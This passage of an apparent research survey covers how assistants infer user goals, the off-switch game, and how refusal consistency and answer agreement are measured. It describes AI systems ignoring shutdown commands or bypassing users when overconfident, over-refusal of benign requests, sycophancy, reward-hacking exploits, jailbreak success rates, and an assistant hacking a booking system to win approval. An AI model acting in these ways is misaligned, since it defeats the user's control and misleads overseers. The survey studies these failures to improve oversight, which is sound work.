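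The method assumes that the user's goal is one of the six items. Suppose the user wants to push aside some loose packaging instead. As the user steers the arm towards it, the probability may concentrate on whichever item lies behind the packaging, and the user gradually loses control of the arm. The user can steer away, but this only moves the probability to another of the six items.

### Certainty when the true goal is missing

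Suppose an assistant observes a user who goes left or right at each step. It considers two possible goals, A and B, and starts by giving each a probability of 0.5. A user with goal A would go left 70% of the time, and a user with goal B would go left 30% of the time. The user actually has a different goal and goes left 60% of the time.

Each move to the left multiplies the odds of A against B by 7/3, and each move to the right divides them by 7/3. After 40 moves, 24 to the left and 16 to the right, the eight extra left moves make the odds (7/3)⁸, or about 879 to 1. Goal A has a probability of 0.9989, and the entropy is 0.009 nats.

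The assistant settles on A because A is less wrong than B. The standard measure of how wrong a candidate is here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the outcomes really have probabilities q and the candidate gives them probabilities p, the divergence is

D(q‖p) = Σ q ln(q/p).

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It is also the extra log loss per move from predicting with p instead of q. In the example, the divergence is 0.023 nats for A and 0.192 for B, so the log odds grow by the difference, an average of 0.169 per move.

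This happens in general. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves that when the true distribution is not among the candidates, the posterior concentrates around the candidate with the smallest KL divergence from it. Berk proved an earlier version in 1966, and *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) extends it to learners whose actions affect the data, as an assistant's usually do. With infinitely many candidates, the result needs some technical conditions, as *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) shows. With a short list like A and B, the result holds if one candidate is closer to the true distribution than the rest and the user makes many moves.

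The posterior measures relative fit, meaning how well each candidate explains the data compared with the others. Absolute fit is whether the best candidate explains the data well at all. A simple test of absolute fit compares the number of left moves with the number A predicts. Out of 40 moves, A predicts 28 to the left with a standard deviation of 2.9, so the observed 24 is only 1.4 standard deviations away. The table continues the example, assuming exactly 60% of moves are to the left.

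| Moves | Probability of A | Entropy (nats) | Misfit of A (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.845 | 0.43 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 0.967 | 0.14 | 1.0 |
| 40 | 0.9989 | 0.009 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 0.99999996 | under 0.000001 | 2.2 |
| 400 | almost exactly 1 | almost exactly 0 | 4.4 |

The assistant becomes certain well before the misfit is visible. Its probability for A passes 95% after about 18 moves, but the misfit takes about 84 moves to reach two standard deviations, a common threshold for suspicion. This is because the logarithm of the odds grows in proportion to the number of moves, while the misfit grows only with the square root of that number.

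The assistant is 99.89% sure that the user's goal is A, but A fits the user's moves very poorly in absolute terms. Its average log loss is 0.696 nats, slightly worse than the 0.693 a coin toss would score.

When the true goal is added to the list with an equal share of the prior, its probability after the same 40 moves is 0.71, A's is 0.29, and the entropy is 0.60 nats instead of 0.009. The user's behaviour hasn't changed, so the earlier certainty came from leaving the true goal off the list.

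The list can also leave out possibilities about what the user believes. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, describe Alice, who prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she could reach through an unlocked building, but she doesn't realise the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows every route will conclude that she prefers fast food.

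Rane and colleagues simulated this in grid mazes where the demonstrator didn't notice the shortcuts and could reach the preferred goal in only one maze out of three. A program that inferred only preferences chose the other goal "confidently and incorrectly". A program that also considered whether the demonstrator knew about the shortcuts got the preference right. The researchers gave the same task to 100 people, whose answers were much closer to the second program's.

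### The off-switch game

An assistant that is nearly certain of its user's goal has little reason to let the user overrule it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows this with a simple model. A robot whose only objective is the user's benefit can take an action worth U to the user, but it is uncertain about U. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait for the user to either allow it or switch the robot off.

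A user who always decides correctly allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)] on average, where E is the expected value under the robot's probabilities. Without the user's decision, the robot can do no better than max(E[U], 0), by either acting or switching itself off. The gain from deferring is the difference:

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

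The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to both a good and a bad result. It falls to zero as the robot's belief about U narrows to a single value.

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.95 and −100 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 9.5 − 5 = 4.5 and waiting is worth 9.5, so waiting gains 5. If the probability of +10 rises to 0.999, acting at once is worth 9.89 and waiting is worth 9.99, so waiting gains only 0.1.

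When the gain is that small, even a slightly unreliable user can make waiting the worse choice. If the user makes the wrong decision 2% of the time, waiting in the second case is worth 9.79 by the robot's own calculation, less than the 9.89 it gets by bypassing the user. In the first case, the same user is still well worth waiting for. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that if the user is not fully rational, a robot that learns preferences from the user's signals will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any belief and any pattern of human error.

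An assistant is sometimes right to bypass its user. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car carrying a toddler to preschool with no adult aboard. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch. They also find that making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants lowers its value to the user. In their simulations, value was highest when the spread of the robot's belief matched that of the correct posterior.

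But the robot computes the gain from its own probabilities, which may come from an incomplete list of goals. If the action would in fact leave the user 100 worse off, being able to stop it is worth 100 to the user, but the robot calculates that value as 0.1. The robot's certainty removes its reason to defer when the user most needs to overrule it.

Posterior entropy also does not depend on the stakes. Suppose the bad result in the second case is −1,000,000 instead of −100. The probabilities are still 0.999 and 0.001, so the entropy is still 0.008 nats. But the expected value of acting at once becomes large and negative, and the gain from deferring rises from 0.1 to 9.99. A controller that sets the robot's authority by entropy alone, as in the shared-control system, would give the robot the same authority in both cases.

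### Uncertainty over the wrong things

A robot can also be very uncertain and still have no reason to obey. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) describes a robot that chooses between a safe action worth 1 to the user and a risky one worth 2 if a parameter θ is 0, or −50 if θ is 1. The user knows θ, but the robot considers both values equally likely.

In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot uses 2 + 52θ instead. The risky action then appears to be worth 2 or 54, both more than 1. The robot takes it whatever the user recommends, and ignores an instruction to shut down because shutting down is worth 0. It does this even when the entropy of its belief about θ is at its maximum, ln 2, because no value of θ would change the choice. Entropy measures only the uncertainty the designers put in, and they didn't include the possibility of a sign error.

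The faulty robot faces θ = 1 in 5% of cases, which lowers the user's expected result by 2.5, enough to make it negative whatever the user does. Forcing the robot to obey shutdown commands raises the best expected result to 0.9, but this fails if the robot can avoid the situations in which the command works. Carey argues for a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately, and a design that gives the robot no incentive to bypass it.

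Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes a broader argument in *Problem of fully updated deference*. Suppose an AI is uncertain about its objective and can learn more by observing people. Letting them shut it down may be better than acting on its current guess, but it may be better still to stay on, learn everything it can, and then pursue the objective it ends up with. Once it expects to learn nothing more, it has no reason to defer. An AI that foresees this may resist being shut down now.

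The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) illustrates the argument with an AI that is certain it should fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, but doesn't know which colour that is. This gives it a reason to ask people. Once they answer "red", it has no further use for them.

The post also includes a reply from Stuart Russell, one of the researchers behind the off-switch game. Russell says an AI could become certain of such an objective only if its prior gave zero probability to everything else, and nobody should build an AI like that. With a broad prior, the AI would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. Russell adds that even if the prior excluded the true objective but included one that was 0.1% different, people would probably do much better than they would without the AI. Yudkowsky answers that the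 AI stops asking when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen before it is certain. He thinks any learning rule people can currently state would end up far from human values.

Astral Codex Ten concludes that the disagreement comes down to whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that it can't correct. The concentration result shows how this could happen if the prior excludes the true goal, because more observation then makes the AI more certain of a wrong one. It doesn't show that the error would be disastrous, as Yudkowsky expects, but it doesn't support Russell's "0.1% different" either. The posterior settles on the goal whose predictions are closest to the observed behaviour, which may not be the goal that would produce results closest to what people want. For example, "keep the patient comfortable" and "keep the patient sedated" might predict almost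 the same actions from a nurse during one night shift but would lead to very different care over a year.

### Adding more candidate goals

One remedy is to give the assistant more goals to consider. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated a robot that receives orders from an imperfect user and estimates how much the user cares about each of ten features of an action. The robot then takes the best action according to that estimate, which may differ from the order. When the robot's model left out some of the features, it disobeyed more than it should have, and the user could be worse off than with a robot that always obeyed. When the model included irrelevant features, the robot was more obedient than with the correct model, and it still eventually did as well as possible. They conclude that including too many features is far better than including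 too few.

A longer list of possible goals slows learning. In the left–right example, distinguishing A from B with 95% confidence takes about 18 moves, but distinguishing the true goal from A takes about 130. A longer list also helps only if it contains the true goal or something close to it, and designers can't tell from the posterior whether it does. The external target here is a set of cases in which users have stated their goals. Designers can use these cases to check how often the goal was on the list and how often the assistant inferred it.

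Language models may make long lists easier to write. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Anca Dragan, who leads work on AI safety at Google DeepMind, describes a robot that is told to clean a room and finds a carefully built house of cards. Ten years ago, she worried that the robot wouldn't be able to tell that it should leave the cards alone, but today a model such as Gemini can answer that correctly. She now worries that developers still can't reliably turn this knowledge into a system's objective. Asking the model what people want isn't reliable yet, because small changes in wording can reverse its answer.

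### Checking whether any candidate fits

An assistant can also test for absolute fit by comparing its model with the user's observed behaviour. Milli and colleagues have the robot obey every order for a trial period (ten orders in their simulation). For each order, the robot estimates the user's preferences from that order alone and checks whether the ordered action is best under that estimate. It nearly always should be if the robot's model has the right features, so frequent mismatches mean that some are probably missing, in which case the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this helped robots with missing features and did no harm to the others.

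Carey gives a case that this test would miss. Suppose a programming error makes the robot treat two different actions as one, and whenever it chooses that action, it performs the worse of the two. The user always orders the better one. The robot's predictions appear perfect during the trial period, so it passes the test, and afterwards it performs the worse action every time. If the better action is shutting down, the robot will never shut down. The test compares predictions with behaviour as the robot records it, so it can't detect an error in the recording.

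Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, build the check into the inference itself. In their example, a person pushes a robot arm down to keep a cup close to the table, but none of the robot's candidate goals mentions the distance to the table. Their model of the person is

P(input u | goal θ, β) ∝ exp(−β × cost of u under θ).

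β measures how closely the person's inputs follow the goal. The inputs are random when β is zero and perfect when it is very high. Most methods fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues infer it together with the goal. If no candidate goal explains the input well, the inferred β is low for all of them, which is a sign that the robot should not rely on its inference.

A basic, acknowledged limitation is that the robot can mistake a missing goal for slight noise in the person's input. In the left–right example, if goal A predicts 70% left moves at β = 1, it predicts 60% at β = 0.48. A user who goes left 60% of the time therefore fits A perfectly, as a somewhat careless user. Goal A still has a probability of 0.96 after 40 moves if β is 0.48 for both goals. To interpret a low β, designers therefore need a second external target, which is how closely people follow a known goal. If users who really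 want A go left 70% of the time, then 60% over several hundred moves suggests that this user wants something else.

### Asking the user

Asking the user directly can settle which goal they have when many observations have not. One action may serve two goals equally well, even when the true goal is among the candidates the assistant considers. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves, for two candidate goals, that if every action that is best for the true goal is also best for the other, then one observed action leaves the probability of the true goal below 1, however rational the user is. In the maze experiments, Ying and colleagues found that adding one spoken instruction, such as a request to unlock the blue door, made the inferences faster and less uncertain.

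The external target is now the user's stated goal, but the assistant has to be able to accept an answer that isn't on its list. If the user wants neither A nor B and the assistant can only ask "A or B?", the reply will make it more certain of a wrong goal. An open question, or the option "neither", avoids this. The assistant also has to ask before it is nearly certain, because the value it calculates for asking shrinks as its certainty grows, as does the gain from deferring. Designers may therefore need to require a question before any high-stakes action, however low the entropy of the assistant's posterior. Dragan similarly recommends rewarding systems for requesting oversight of consequential decisions.

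People can also approve of something they don't fully understand. In one of Dragan's examples, a user asks an assistant to book a table at a full restaurant. The assistant hacks the booking system and replaces another customer's name with the user's. The user sees only the reservation and approves. The user's approval is a useful target only if it covers both the result and how the assistant got it.

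Agreement with another agent is not a substitute for the user's answer. Maisto, Donnarumma and Pezzulo (2022), in *Interactive Inference*, simulated two agents in a maze that succeed if they both press the red button or both press the blue one. Neither starts with a preference, and each infers the shared goal from the other's movements. Over repeated trials their beliefs converged, often reaching complete certainty by the end of a trial, and their success rate became nearly perfect. The colour they first settled on was random, so if a user had wanted red, some pairs would have agreed on blue with the same certainty. In another simulation, one agent knew the correct colour from the start and could take a longer route to make it clear to the other, so the pair had information about the right goal that was independent of their agreement.

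## How consistently a model refuses

An assistant has to work out what its user wants and also decide whether to help. A refusal is a response that declines to do what the user asked. A request is harmful if the model should refuse it under the developer's policy, and benign if the model should answer it. Over-refusal means refusing benign requests. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a user who asked Llama-2 how to kill a Python process, which only means stopping a program. The model replied that it could not help harm "any living being, including a Python process".

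Refusal consistency is how often a model makes the same decision when somebody repeats or rewords a request.

### The Safety Stability Index

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, collected 20 responses to each of 876 harmful requests. A second language model, acting as a judge, labelled each response "refuse", "partial" (limited help with warnings) or "comply". The Safety Stability Index of a request is

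SSI = (number of responses with the most common label) / 20.

This is the largest share, max p, computed over three outcomes. Here are four ways a model might respond to one harmful request:

| Refuse | Partial | Comply | SSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 1.00 |
| 17 | 0 | 3 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0 | 17 | 0.85 |

A model that complies every time gets a perfect score and scores higher than one that refuses 17 times in 20. Larsen calls a request unstable if its index is below 0.8, so none of these four would count as unstable.

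The 20 responses came from four temperatures, which control how random the sampling is, with five random seeds at each. Larsen tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label. Most safety benchmarks test each request once, and the data support Larsen's main conclusion that one test is not enough.

They don't support using the index to choose a model.

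| Model | Mean SSI | Requests with more than one label | Responses that refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.965 | 18.4% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.944 | 27.3% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.938 | 27.7% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.938 | 26.3% | 81.3% |

All the requests were harmful, so a higher refusal rate is better. The most stable model refused least often, and the model that refused most often tied for least stable. Gemma 3 complied fully in about 7% of its responses and Qwen3 in about 1%. Four models are too few to show that more stable models generally comply more, but they do show that the stability index can't replace the refusal rate.

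Comparing requests within each model gives more favourable results. The rank correlation between a request's stability and how often the model complied with it was between −0.47 and −0.70, so the stable requests were mostly ones the model refused. A low stability index therefore identified requests that the model sometimes complied with.

But this correlation depends on the models refusing most of the time. The index is the share of responses with the most common label, so each compliance lowers it when that label is "refuse" and raises it when that label is "comply". We should expect the correlation to reverse in a model that complies with most harmful requests. Larsen reports refusal rates next to the index, so readers can tell which case applies.

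### Rewording the request

In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) varied the wording of prompts instead of repeating the same text. They define semantic confusion as refusing a request while answering a close paraphrase of it. To measure it, they generated five paraphrases of each of 2,000 prompts from existing collections and used automatic checks to keep the meaning close and the prompts harmless.

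For each refused prompt, their program finds the five most similar prompts that the model answered. It scores each pair as

0.4 × (difference in token meanings) + 0.1 × (difference in token probabilities) + 0.5 × (difference in perplexity),

where perplexity is a measure of how improbable the whole prompt is according to the model. The average over the five pairs is the prompt's Confusion Index. The Confusion Rate is the share of refused prompts whose index is at least 0.75, and the Confusion Depth is the standard deviation of the index.

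If a model refuses everything, the index is undefined because there are no answered prompts to compare with. By definition, such a model has no semantic confusion, and neither does a model that answers everything. The false refusal rate distinguishes the two models, because every prompt is supposed to be benign and the rate is therefore 100% for the first and zero for the second. Anonto and colleagues report both measures and present the index as an addition to the false refusal rate.

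They found that Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B refused almost the same share of prompts (4.65% and 4.66%) but had very different Confusion Rates (40.88% and 0.40%), and they conclude that Qwen3's refusals are far more coherent. The models differ less than these rates suggest, since their average Confusion Indexes were 0.737 for Mistral and 0.670 for Qwen3. With standard deviations of just under 0.04, the cut-off of 0.75 is just above Mistral's average but about two standard deviations above Qwen3's.

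A more basic problem with the formula is that the score rises with the difference between the refused prompt and the answered ones. If a model answered one prompt and refused an almost identical one, every term would be close to zero, even though this is the plainest kind of contradiction. A simpler measure would count the groups of paraphrases in which the model refuses some and answers others. A model that refuses everything would still get a perfect score on that count, so the count would need the false refusal rate beside it.

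### Testing both kinds of request

Near-total refusal occurs in practice. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, gave four open models 100 harmful requests and 100 benign ones on matching themes, each in plain text and in a disguised format of the kind people use to get around safety training. In plain text, Llama 3.1 8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the benign ones. In the disguised format, it refused 99% of each.

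Qwen2.5 7B refused 91% of the disguised harmful requests but only 30% of the disguised benign ones. A benchmark with only harmful requests would therefore rank Llama higher, although its decisions no longer depended on what the user was asking for. Zhang and colleagues measure this dependence with the harm gap:

harm gap = (share of harmful requests refused) − (share of benign requests refused).

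Unlike the stability index, the harm gap is anchored. It is 1 for a model that refuses exactly the right requests, −1 for one that refuses exactly the wrong ones, and 0 for one that refuses everything or nothing. On the disguised requests, the gap was 0 for Llama and 0.61 for Qwen2.5. Zhang and colleagues take no position on whether blanket refusal is acceptable in a format that few legitimate users write in, which is a question for the developer's policy.

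A model's over-refusal rate is also a poor predictor of how often it complies with harmful requests. Al Hasan and Biswas found a correlation of −0.032 between the two rates across 21 open models. On one benchmark, Qwen2.5 7B refused 0.8% of benign requests and gave unsafe responses to 0.16% of harmful ones. Airavata, a model developed for Indian users, did much worse on both, at 40.7% and 11.7%.

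Over-refusals are often consistent too. In August 2026, Jordan sent 5,914 benign prompts to six commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and repeated each refused prompt four times (*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, 2026). Depending on the model, 1.9% to 15.0% of the refused prompts drew a mixture of refusals and answers. These figures are rough, because they rise to between 21.8% and 34.5% under the most permissive way of handling disagreements between judges. But on either count, most of the refused prompts did not draw mixed responses, so a stability index would give many over-refusals a high score.

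Jordan also found that about half of Opus 5's refusals, across harmful and benign prompts together, came from a separate classifier that blocked the request before or while the model responded. Someone who measures only the final outcome could therefore attribute the classifier's consistency to the model.

### Training for consistency

Developers can also train for consistency directly. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) use this training against sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user's stated opinion even when it is wrong, and jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a harmful request so that the model answers it. A model with either problem may behave well when asked plainly but badly when the prompt contains an extra cue.

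Their main method records the model's response to the plain prompt. They then add the cue, such as "I like answer A" or an instruction to play an amoral character, and train the model to give the recorded response to the altered prompt. In a second version, they train the model's internal activations on the altered prompt to match those on the plain one. Both versions use the model's own behaviour without the cue as the target.

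The first method reduced the success rate of jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9% on one test set. It also increased over-refusal, and the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1% on another set. Irpan and colleagues had left out the usual training examples against over-refusal and expect adding them to help. The method also made Gemma 2 27B less sycophantic. The model resisted users' wrong suggestions 80.0% of the time, up from 70.4%, with no loss of accuracy on the plain questions.

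The jailbreak training worked because Irpan and colleagues made sure the reference responses were good. They kept only examples in which the model refused the plain request and answered the jailbroken one. They warn that "it is possible to train the model to be consistently *unsafe*". Without the filter, a model that gives instructions for making a weapon when asked plainly would learn to give them under every jailbreak too, so it would become more consistent as its behaviour got worse.

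Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when the reference is bad. They trained open models to misbehave and then applied seven consistency methods, including both of Irpan and colleagues'. The sycophantic models had learned to confirm whatever answer a user proposed to an arithmetic problem, and their responses to plain prompts were often sycophantic already. Irpan and colleagues' method that trains on responses raised sycophancy by an average of 10.0 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and their other method raised it by an average of 18.8 points.

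Even with a bad reference, the same two methods reduced exploitation by about 50 percentage points in models trained to exploit flaws in how a task is scored. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training reinforces sycophancy because it is a stable habit, while these exploits vary from case to case and are easily disrupted. Consistency may not be the cause of much of the improvement, since training models on one of their own responses to each prompt, without selecting for agreement, also reduced exploitation, by 7.1 points on average. A developer would have to measure the bad behaviour itself to learn whether training had increased or reduced it.

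*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes a method that produces the training signal during training instead of once beforehand, and reports that the improvements generalise better. But the model and its teacher start as identical copies, so the reference still comes from the model itself.

### What counts as a refusal

Checking a model's decisions against a policy requires a judge that can recognise a refusal. Larsen had two language models, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, label the same 35,005 responses, and they agreed on 89.1%. Most responses were refusals, however, so two judges assigning labels at random, each at its own usual rates, would have agreed on about 71%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

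κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.891 − 0.712) / (1 − 0.712) = 0.62.

Researchers conventionally call a kappa of 0.62 substantial agreement, but the judges disagreed most on an important distinction, whether a response complied or refused. Of the 2,915 responses that Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled "comply", Llama labelled 940, about a third, as refusals. Larsen did not compare either judge's labels with human labels, so the kappa measures the labels' reliability but not their validity.

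Al Hasan and Biswas also found that their two judges agreed closely on over-refusal, with a kappa of 0.85, but their estimates of harmful compliance for Llama 3.1 8B differed tenfold, at 0.11% and 1.12%. A refusal is usually easy to recognize, but it is much harder to decide whether a response full of warnings has given harmful help.

Some researchers compare their automatic judges with people. Jordan labelled 100 responses, mostly chosen because they were hard to judge. When the two automatic judges agreed with each other, Jordan agreed with them 91% of the time. In seven of the judges' eight errors, they counted a response as declining when Jordan counted it as complying. Such errors make a model look safer on harmful requests and more over-cautious on benign ones.

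Searching for phrases such as "sorry" or "can't", as Anonto and colleagues did, is cheaper than using judges but less accurate. Jordan's search for typical refusal phrases put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, compared with 20.9% according to the judges. For Opus 5, the search underestimated the rate, at 7.0% compared with the judges' 11.5%.

Even a perfect judge would need a written policy on how to count partial responses. The average share of Larsen's requests with mixed labels falls from 24.9% to 11.4% if partial responses count as refusals, and to 17.8% if they count as compliance. The policy also has to specify which requests a model should refuse. Requests for copyrighted text were the least stable in Larsen's data, with a mean index of 0.568, compared with 0.990 for requests about self-harm. Larsen suggests that the models' training left it unclear whether reproducing copyrighted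 text is harmful.

### What repeated testing adds

Consistency becomes informative once developers have a policy, requests of both kinds and a judge checked against people. Two models might each refuse 85% of harmful requests overall, but model A refuses each request 85% of the time, while model B always refuses 85% of the requests and never refuses the rest. Somebody who asks once has the same chance of getting harmful help from either model. Somebody who makes each request 20 times will get help from model A on 96% of requests (1 − 0.85²⁰), but from model B on only 15%. Developers can detect this difference by testing each request repeatedly, but not from the overall refusal rate.

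The most common label is a poor summary for this purpose. Larsen recommends at least three samples per request, because the majority label of three matches the majority label of all 20 about 95% of the time. But a request with 17 refusals and three compliances is labeled a refusal, even though the three compliances are what an attacker needs. Among the 454 combinations of model and request with at least one full compliance, the median expected number of attempts before the first full compliance was two.

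Rare failures take far more samples to detect than common ones. If a model fails on a request with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in N independent samples is (1 − p)ᴺ. For a failure rate of 1%, that chance is 95% with five samples and 22% with 150.

Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, sampled Qwen2.5 7B repeatedly on 5,694 prompts. Going from five samples per prompt to 150 barely changed the overall rate of unsafe responses, from 7.50% to 7.54%. But the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response doubled, from 771 to 1,554.

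Sampling every prompt 150 times takes a lot of compute, so a model was trained on the five-sample results to predict which of the apparently safe prompts would fail later. Of the tenth it ranked riskiest, 40.8% did fail, compared with 16.0% of all the apparently safe prompts. Developers could therefore focus repeated tests on the prompts most likely to fail.

Judging errors also accumulate over many samples. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, it has a 78% chance of flagging at least one of 150 safe responses to a prompt. One of the researchers labelled 200 responses by hand and found that about 19% of those Broadwater and Broadwater's automatic judge had called failures were not failures. Some of the newly discovered failures are therefore probably mistakes by the judge, and a person should check them before a developer acts on them.

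## Whether repeated answers and different models agree

People also repeat questions of fact, usually because they have no answer key. They ask one model the same question many times, or ask several models once, and trust the answer if most responses agree. This works if the wrong answers differ from one another, but not if many of them are the same, as with the popular misconception described earlier.

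### From voting to semantic entropy

Wang and colleagues proposed self-consistency in 2022 as a way to get better answers, not to measure confidence. At the time, a model typically solved a mathematics problem by writing out one chain of reasoning, using the most probable token at each step. Self-consistency instead samples many chains and takes the most common final answer.

In one of their problems, a cyclist stops twice on a 60-mile trip, first after 20 miles and then 15 miles before the end, and the model must find the distance between the stops. When Google's PaLM-540B wrote a single chain of reasoning, it answered 40 miles because it left out the last 15 miles. Two sampled chains reached the right answer, 25 miles, one by calculating 60 − 20 − 15 and the other by calculating 45 − 20.

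Voting works better with this variety. On one set of mathematics questions, a smaller model got 25.3% right with ten randomly sampled chains per question, but 21.2% with ten chains from beam search, which keeps only the most probable continuations and so produces more similar chains. Wang and colleagues also suggested using the votes to measure uncertainty, since low agreement may be a sign that the model doesn't know the answer. Treating high agreement as a sign that the answer is right is a stronger claim.

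Counting matching answers is easy when the answer is a number or an option letter, but in free text the same answer can be worded in many ways. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy to handle this. It is the entropy over groups of answers that mean the same thing. A small language model trained to recognise implication puts two answers in the same group if it finds that each implies the other, given the question.

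Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy over the three wordings is 0.94 nats, which suggests a lot of uncertainty. Grouping the answers by meaning gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33 nats.

The grouping is fairly accurate. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 answers by hand and agreed with the program on 92.7% of them for one set of questions and 95.5% for another. But in an example from Farquhar and colleagues, who developed the method further, some of a model's sampled answers about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service gave the full date and others only the year. The program put them in separate groups, so it flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

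Grouping answers by meaning removes uncertainty about wording, but the relabelling argument still applies. If the model had answered "Rome", "It's Rome" and "London" with the same three probabilities, the semantic entropy would still be 0.33.

### Errors that repeat

Semantic entropy is meant to detect errors that change from run to run. For example, a model asked what the drug sotorasib targets might sometimes name the right mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how well the method detects high-agreement errors, which don't change. They took a model's most probable answer to each question and sampled 15 more. When the first answer was wrong, they counted it as a high-agreement error if all 15 samples meant the same thing, and as an inconsistent error if any sample differed.

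Each detection method's score is its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For semantic entropy, this is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B on a set of science questions.

| Detection method | Inconsistent errors | High-agreement errors |
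|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe trained on the model's activations | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

This case is typical for semantic entropy. Across four models and two sets of questions, its AUROC averages 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on high-agreement errors. Six of the eight results on high-agreement errors were worse than chance.

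The poor result follows partly from how Tan and colleagues defined these errors. They selected errors on which every sample agreed, so the entropy should be close to zero. A right answer can either tie with these errors at zero entropy or have higher entropy, which lowers the detector's score. The best score to expect is therefore about 0.5.

The methods in the other rows are more informative because they do not count agreement. Those methods, including the probes trained on labelled answers, also did worse on high-agreement errors. This suggests that these errors resemble right answers inside the model as well as in its output. Probing a second model's activations helped, but that probe also needed labels.

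Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many high-agreement errors or slightly more. High-agreement errors therefore make up a greater share of larger models' errors, so we should expect consistency checks to catch a smaller share of errors as models improve.

### How well agreement predicts correctness

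Kaihua Ding's *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* tests the agreement score directly. In a graduate computer science course, 53 students put questions to three sizes of OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-4.1 and sampled 50 answers each time, 265,000 in total. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers below 1,000.

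Ding computed the rank correlation between how much the answers agreed and whether the most common one was right. A rank correlation is 1 if two quantities always rise together and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 and was lowest for the full-size model on GPQA. The table shows the effect on GPQA of accepting only results with at least 80% agreement. Its rows cover partly different questions.

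| Model | Wrong overall | Results with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning first | 42% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% |

The threshold removes a useful share of the mini model's errors, but it lowers the full-size model's error rate only from 52% to 48%. The full-size model gave the same answer more often than the mini model when asked repeatedly, but it was no more accurate on these questions, so its consistency was weak evidence that its answers were right.

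The 48% has a 95% confidence interval of 40% to 56%. It is also uncertain because the students did not record which version of each model they used, and a few GPQA questions seem to be ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key. Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with known versions. Both models were right on 48% of them, but average agreement was 0.89 for the full-size model and 0.82 for the mini model. In a similarly small test of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of questions and was wrong on 36% of those. For the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20% of high-agreement answers were wrong.

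Some of the agreement was on an option's position rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, the mini model's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and its most common answer had the same content in every order on only 35% of the questions.

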